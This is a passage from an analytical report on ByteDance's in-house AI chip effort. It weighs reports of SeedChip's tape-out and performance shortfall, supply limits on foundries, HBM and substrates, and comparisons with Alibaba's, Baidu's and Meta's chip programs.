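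ByteDance was still looking abroad for chips for its most demanding work. In March it was reportedly planning to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through the cloud company Aolani Cloud. The US rule of November 2026 put such arrangements in doubt, which makes Zhu's "may" more important to ByteDance than it would have been a year earlier.

### Alibaba, Baidu and their outside customers

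Alibaba has gone further than ByteDance with its own chips. Its chip unit, T-Head, had shipped 560,000 Zhenwu AI chips by April 2026, according to 潮新闻's *阿里巴巴：芯片子公司平头哥已申请独立上市* (2026). This is more than five times ByteDance's target for SeedChip's first year, although Alibaba needed several years to ship that many. In March, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said that T-Head's annual revenue was running at more than 10 billion yuan. Cambricon earned 6.5 billion yuan in 2025.

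The next Zhenwu chip, the V900, has 216 gigabytes of memory and is three times as fast as the current M890, by Alibaba's own figures. Mass production is due in the first quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Alibaba Plans Zhenwu V900 Chip Mass Production in First Quarter of 2027* (2026). A model the size of Seed1.5-Thinking, with 200 billion parameters at one byte each, would just fit on one V900 but needs two H200s.

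T-Head filed confidentially for a Hong Kong stock listing on September 11, 2026, and Alibaba disclosed the filing in November. T-Head, which will remain an Alibaba subsidiary, reportedly hopes to raise $2 billion to $3 billion in 2027, according to 杨 (2026), in *消息称阿里平头哥计划明年赴港IPO*. Alibaba says the listing will let investors value the chip business separately, according to Yicai's *Alibaba’s Chipmaking Arm T-Head Files for Spin-Off Listing in Hong Kong* (2026).

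Investors can do that because T-Head has customers besides its parent. More than 650 companies were using Zhenwu chips by June. 杨 puts the outside share at over 60 percent but doesn't make clear whether that is a share of customers or of chips. Baidu also has outside customers for Kunlunxin's chips, including Tencent. Samsung made Baidu's first Kunlun chip.

ByteDance's program has no reported outside buyers, and in 2022 the company said its chips were for its own use. Without outside sales, development costs are spread over fewer chips. If development costs $300 million, as assumed earlier, the cost per chip is $3,000 in a run of 100,000 and about $540 in a run of 560,000, which is Alibaba's total. The real gap is smaller because Alibaba's total covers more than one design. Outside sales also give a chip unit income that doesn't depend on its parent's budget, and other buyers if the parent's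 plans change.

Software may matter even more. Each outside customer runs different models, finds different faults and does some of the work of adapting programs to the chip. For example, *字节跳动回应国产芯片采用进度* (吕, 2026) reports that the Chinese AI company MiniMax has adapted its new M4 model to large clusters of Zhenwu M890s. ByteDance's engineers have to do all of this work themselves. Its cloud business could rent out computing power on SeedChips, but customers who only buy tokens from Doubao's models don't work with the chip's software.

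Outside customers can choose another supplier, so their orders are evidence that a chip is worth its price. A team that supplies only its own company can keep making a chip for years even if nobody else would buy it.

ByteDance can design a chip only for its own models. It probably has enough traffic to justify a large production run without selling chips to other companies, and selling them would leave it with fewer for itself when chips are scarce.

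### Why Chinese suppliers cannot simply make more

In early December 2026, four people told Reuters that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). ByteDance planned to invest more in its own processors and keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon, according to TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026). None of the three had settled on an amount.

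They may have trouble spending the money. Tencent alone was considering moving up to 15 billion yuan, which would buy 210,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 950PRs at the prices Reuters reported in March. That is 28 to 40 percent of the number Huawei planned to ship in 2026.

Customers who want much more computing power need more chips or better ones, because engineers have already made much of the improvement possible through software. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek got one important step of prefill to run at 425 trillion operations a second on Huawei's Ascend 950, about 98.5 percent of the chip's peak, 吕 reports. That implies a peak of about 430 trillion, which is less than half of what an H200 can do if the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic.

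Huawei already takes up much of the advanced capacity at the Chinese foundry SMIC, and US controls make it difficult for SMIC to expand. According to TrendForce, SMIC probably also makes Cambricon's Siyuan 590, on a process called N+2. Cambricon had supply problems in late 2025, and mass production of its Siyuan 690, originally due by the end of that year, was expected to slip to the second half of 2026.

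Foreign foundries were also becoming harder to use. TSMC had suspended some Chinese designers' orders for advanced chips and was steering them toward its much older 28- and 40-nanometer processes, according to a November Reuters report relayed by 凤凰网. The US rules also restrict Chinese designers' use of Samsung's advanced processes, according to CFi.CN's *美出口限制升级 腾讯阿里字节AI预算大转向国产芯片* (2026).

A SeedChip made by Samsung would add to the number of accelerators available to ByteDance. If SMIC made it instead, the wafers would have to come from a supply that Huawei and Cambricon already compete for, and ByteDance might get fewer chips from those two companies.

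US controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold on its own have left Chinese chip companies short of it. Huawei's basic 950PR avoids the problem by using slower memory. MiniMax changed its model instead. M4 uses sparse attention, in which the model consults only selected parts of the conversation for each new token. Together with other changes, this cuts the KV cache per token to a quarter of its previous size, and M4 keeps most of what remains on solid-state drives. MiniMax reports that decode became eight times as fast. The same reduction would shrink the cache for the 128,000-token conversation in the earlier example from 42.9 gigabytes to less than 11. But the model's weights still have to be in fast memory, so these changes reduce the need for HBM without removing it.

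A substrate is the small, rigid board that the chips in a package sit on, made of layers of copper wiring separated by insulation. The contacts under a processor are roughly a tenth of a millimeter apart, too close for an ordinary circuit board. The substrate's wiring connects them to more widely spaced ones on its underside, bringing in power and carrying data in both directions. The substrate also supports the chips as they heat up and cool down. In packages with HBM, the processor and memory usually sit on a thin slice of silicon that connects them, which sits on top of the substrate.

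AI accelerators cannot work without a substrate, and the large, many-layered substrates they need are difficult to make. If each layer has a 98 percent chance of coming out right, 82 percent of ten-layer substrates will work, but only 67 percent of twenty-layer substrates. A manufacturer also gets fewer large substrates from each panel of material.

ByteDance was reportedly preparing to spend 100 billion yuan ($14.9 billion) a year on substrates by 2030, according to Wang (2026), in *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage*. That is surprisingly large, about half of the capital expenditure that ByteDance planned in May for all of 2026. Even at a generous $500 per substrate, the money would buy about 30 million a year, 300 times the number of SeedChips planned for 2026. The figure may include other parts of the package or the chips themselves, or it may be too high.

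The substrate shortage is more plausible than the budget. Wang says ByteDance is competing for substrates with Huawei's chip company HiSilicon, the Chinese processor maker Hygon and several large packaging companies. If ByteDance bought up substrates for its own chips, it could therefore delay the chips it had ordered from Huawei.

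## The chip's tape-out and performance shortfall, reported in November 2026

In November 2026, LatePost reported that a ByteDance AI accelerator had reached tape-out that year but performed below expectations. Shi Yunfeng, who led the teams working on AI chips and data processing units (DPUs), had submitted a resignation and was handing over the work. According to TechNode, which summarized the report on November 13, the AI chip team is developing a successor.

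The chip that fell short of expectations is the accelerator ByteDance modeled on Google's TPUs. TechNode does not give its speed, the size of the shortfall or the foundry that made it, and does not call it SeedChip. The expectations may have been based on ByteDance's own simulations, Nvidia's H20, or whatever Huawei could sell ByteDance by then.

TechNode gives no reason for Shi's resignation and does not connect it with the chip's performance. Shi had been at ByteDance for eight years, since before it had an AI chip team, and may have left for unrelated reasons. TechNode does not name a replacement to lead the work on the successor chip.

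TechNode's summary includes no reply from ByteDance, and LatePost is the only source for the claim about performance. But LatePost has followed the program since at least 2022, and ByteDance is unlikely to have planted such an unflattering story.

### The chips that reportedly worked the first time

鲍 had given a more positive account in June, writing that several of ByteDance's tape-outs had reportedly succeeded on the first attempt and that early chips were already in volume deployment. 鲍 makes this claim in a paragraph about SeedChip and names no source.

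A first tape-out normally counts as a success if engineers find no fault serious enough that they must correct the design and fabricate the chip again. A chip that gets every calculation right but runs at two-thirds of its intended speed could meet that standard, so both accounts could be true even if they describe the same chip.

But the dates suggest that they concern different chips. Fabrication usually takes about half a year, so a chip taped out in January 2026 would have come back in July, after 鲍's article appeared. Any chip deployed in volume by June was probably older. It could have been the AI chip that ByteDance had reportedly taped out by 2022, or the 7-nanometer AI processor that, according to Fortune (2024), Broadcom was already supplying for ByteDance's data centers.

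Some of the successes may not have been AI accelerators. Elsewhere in the article, 鲍 says "several" of ByteDance's in-house chips worked the first time but doesn't specify what kind they were. By then ByteDance also had its own DPU, video processor and CPU.

### Which reported chip is SeedChip

Between 2024 and 2026, news reports described ByteDance's AI chips in at least six ways: as 5-nanometer designs planned with Broadcom, a processor matching the H20, SeedChip, a finished design that Qualcomm would help produce, a chip resembling Groq's, and the accelerator in LatePost's report. Some of these descriptions probably refer to the same chip, since even a team of more than 500 people is unlikely to have been working on six separate accelerators.

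| Possible match | Evidence for | Evidence against | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatePost's accelerator and the H20-class processor | The South China Morning Post reported progress on a tape-out in December 2025, and LatePost dates the tape-out to 2026 | No direct evidence | Probable |
| LatePost's accelerator and SeedChip | Both are ByteDance's own AI accelerators, with first samples due in the same year | Samples in March would normally require a tape-out in 2025 | More likely than not |
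| SeedChip and a chip from the 2024 plan | Tom's Hardware treats them as one project | ByteDance was not using TSMC in September 2025 and was talking to Samsung in February 2026 | Weak |
| LatePost's accelerator and the design for Qualcomm | That design was finished by May 2026 | A source said the talks with Qualcomm concerned video processors | Weak |
| SeedChip and the design for Qualcomm | ByteDance needed manufacturing capacity for both | The same source's account, and no report gives the design's name | Weak |
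| LatePost's accelerator and the Groq-style chip | Both are AI chips designed for ByteDance | The Groq-style chip was still in development at the end of May | Very unlikely |

If LatePost's accelerator is the H20-class processor, the comparison with the H20 was probably a prediction, because in December 2025 ByteDance was still working on the tape-out and had no finished chips to measure. In that case, the shortfall could mean that the real chip was slower than an H20.

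The March date for samples is the main reason to doubt that the accelerator is SeedChip. The simplest explanation is that ByteDance missed that date, which is common in chip projects. LatePost could also have been describing a revised version of a chip that ByteDance first taped out in 2025.

Tom's Hardware wrote that ByteDance started designing SeedChip with TSMC in 2024 and that tape-out and mass production were still to come in 2026. This may be a guess based on The Information's 2024 report about the plan with TSMC. The Tom's Hardware article also confuses ByteDance's CPU with its Groq-style chip.

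The article also appeared no earlier than the end of May. If SeedChip had not taped out by then, its first samples would normally have arrived at the end of November, after LatePost's report, and the disappointing chip would have to be a different one. It seems more likely that Tom's Hardware was repeating an out-of-date schedule.

The finished design in the Qualcomm report was most likely an AI accelerator or a video processor. It was almost certainly not ByteDance's next CPU, because in May the company had still not chosen between Arm and RISC-V, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance is building its own CPUs on Arm and RISC-V*. If the design was the accelerator LatePost reported on, ByteDance may have been arranging production before it knew how fast the chip was.

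Liu and Osawa's *China's ByteDance Developing New AI Chips Like Those from Nvidia Partner Groq* describes a chip that probably could not have shown a performance shortfall by mid-November, because its samples would not have been due until December even if ByteDance had taped it out in early June. The chip could be the successor that LatePost mentions, but no source connects the two, and ByteDance may be running the projects in parallel.

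### How a working chip can disappoint

Memory is an obvious place to look. Suppose that ByteDance planned a chip with six stacks of HBM, each delivering 800 gigabytes a second. The total would match the H200's, which allowed 240 tokens a second for one user in the earlier example. If electrical noise caused errors at full speed, engineers might have to run each stack at 640 gigabytes a second:

6 × 640 GB per second ÷ 20 GB per token = 192 tokens per second

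The chip would give correct answers, but 20 percent more slowly. A shortage could have a similar effect. If ByteDance could get only older stacks that deliver 670 gigabytes a second, the limit would be about 200 tokens.

Heat can also slow a chip. If the processor gets too hot at its intended clock speed, engineers have to lower the speed, which slows its arithmetic in proportion. Users would wait longer for prefill but notice little change during decode, which depends mainly on memory.

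Immature software can waste more time than either of these problems. A model might run 600 operations to produce one token. If the software leaves a gap of 5 microseconds after each one, the gaps add 3 milliseconds per token. Reading the weights takes about 4.2 milliseconds on a chip with the H200's memory, so each token would take 7.2 milliseconds and the limit would fall from 240 tokens a second to about 140. A better compiler can shorten these gaps by combining operations or preparing the next one before the last has finished. Engineers can make that improvement on existing chips, whereas a fault in the memory connections may require another tape-out.

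The models may also have changed while ByteDance was designing the chip, which is a risk with any custom design.

Mixture-of-experts models could cause this problem for a TPU-style chip. In the earlier example, a grid with 256 units on each side did useful work 66 percent of the time on a batch of 1,000 tokens. Now suppose that the model has 50 experts and sends each token to five of them. Each expert receives 100 tokens on average. Because every expert has its own weights, the grid has to process these tokens as a separate batch:

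100 ÷ (2 × 256 + 100) ≈ 16 percent

The chip can recover some of the lost time by overlapping the batches or serving more users at once. But a design that looked efficient for older models could still be much less efficient for newer ones. ByteDance published Seed1.5-Thinking, a mixture-of-experts model, in 2025. By then, the design of a chip taped out in 2026 was probably well under way.

US export limits alone do not explain the shortfall. They could have made ByteDance choose a slow design, but its engineers would have known it was slow before sending it to the foundry.

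TechNode does not say which of these problems, if any, affected ByteDance's chip. The work on a successor is consistent with a hardware fault, but it is weak evidence of one because chip teams often start the next design before the current one is in production.

### Meta's abandoned inference chip

Meta was also disappointed by its first in-house inference chip. Reuters reported in 2023 that Meta had tried the chip in a small deployment, canceled plans for a wider one in 2022, and ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs instead.

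The canceled chip was probably the first MTIA, which Meta described publicly in May 2023. Meta designed it in 2020 to run recommendation models, and TSMC made it on a 7-nanometer process. It used only 25 watts, and in Meta's tests it was more efficient than a GPU on simple and medium-sized models. Meta said it had not yet optimized the chip for the most complex models. The chip worked, but Meta needed one that could handle larger models.

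Meta kept developing its own chips, and in 2024 it introduced a second MTIA, which it used to choose posts and ads for Facebook and Instagram. By March 2026 it had deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips, by its own count, and had announced four more designs, from the MTIA 300 to the MTIA 500. The later ones are mainly for running generative AI models.

Meta took about two years to go from canceling its first chip to using the successor in production. ByteDance also has a large recommendation business where it can try out new chips, and its team has now taken an accelerator through tape-out. But Meta could buy as many Nvidia GPUs as it could afford while it tried again, and have TSMC make its next chip without a US license. ByteDance can do neither, so it has more reason than Meta did to use a chip that falls short.

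### The fate of the 2026 targets

No source reports that SeedChip's samples arrived in March or that ByteDance made 100,000 of the chips in 2026. At the end of June, 鲍 still described making 100,000 chips as a plan for the year, and TrendForce noted that ByteDance had not publicly disclosed its progress.

鲍 also writes that mass production usually starts 18 to 24 months after a chip's design is final. At that pace, ByteDance would have needed a final design by June 2025 to start mass production by the end of 2026. If SeedChip is the accelerator that taped out in 2026, it would normally reach mass production in the second half of 2027 at the earliest.

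If ByteDance ordered production wafers before it tested the samples, it might own many underperforming chips, and using them could still make sense. Suppose that each chip cost $7,500 and should have produced 2,440 tokens a second, like the H200 in the earlier example, but produced only two-thirds of that.

| Chip | Price | Tokens per second | Price per 1,000 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
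| SeedChip as planned | $7,500 | 2,440 | about $3,100 |
| SeedChip at two-thirds speed | $7,500 | about 1,630 | about $4,600 |
| H200 | $20,000 | 2,440 | about $8,200 |

Even the slower chip would cost little more than half as much as an H200 for the same output, not counting electricity, servers or design. On price alone, ByteDance could tolerate a considerable performance shortfall.

Memory is a better reason to wait for the successor. To match the performance it planned to get from 100,000 chips, ByteDance would need 150,000 of the slower ones. At 141 gigabytes of HBM each, they would need 21 million gigabytes instead of 14 million. HBM is so scarce that ByteDance might do better to save it for a faster chip. Unless ByteDance had placed large orders before it discovered the shortfall, it probably made only enough chips for testing and a limited deployment.

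The successor is unlikely to make up the lost time quickly. If ByteDance began designing it in July 2026 and matched OpenAI's nine months for Jalapeño, tape-out would come in April 2027 and samples in October. Testing the samples and starting volume production would probably take until 2028. Volume production could start earlier if the design was already well advanced when LatePost reported on it.
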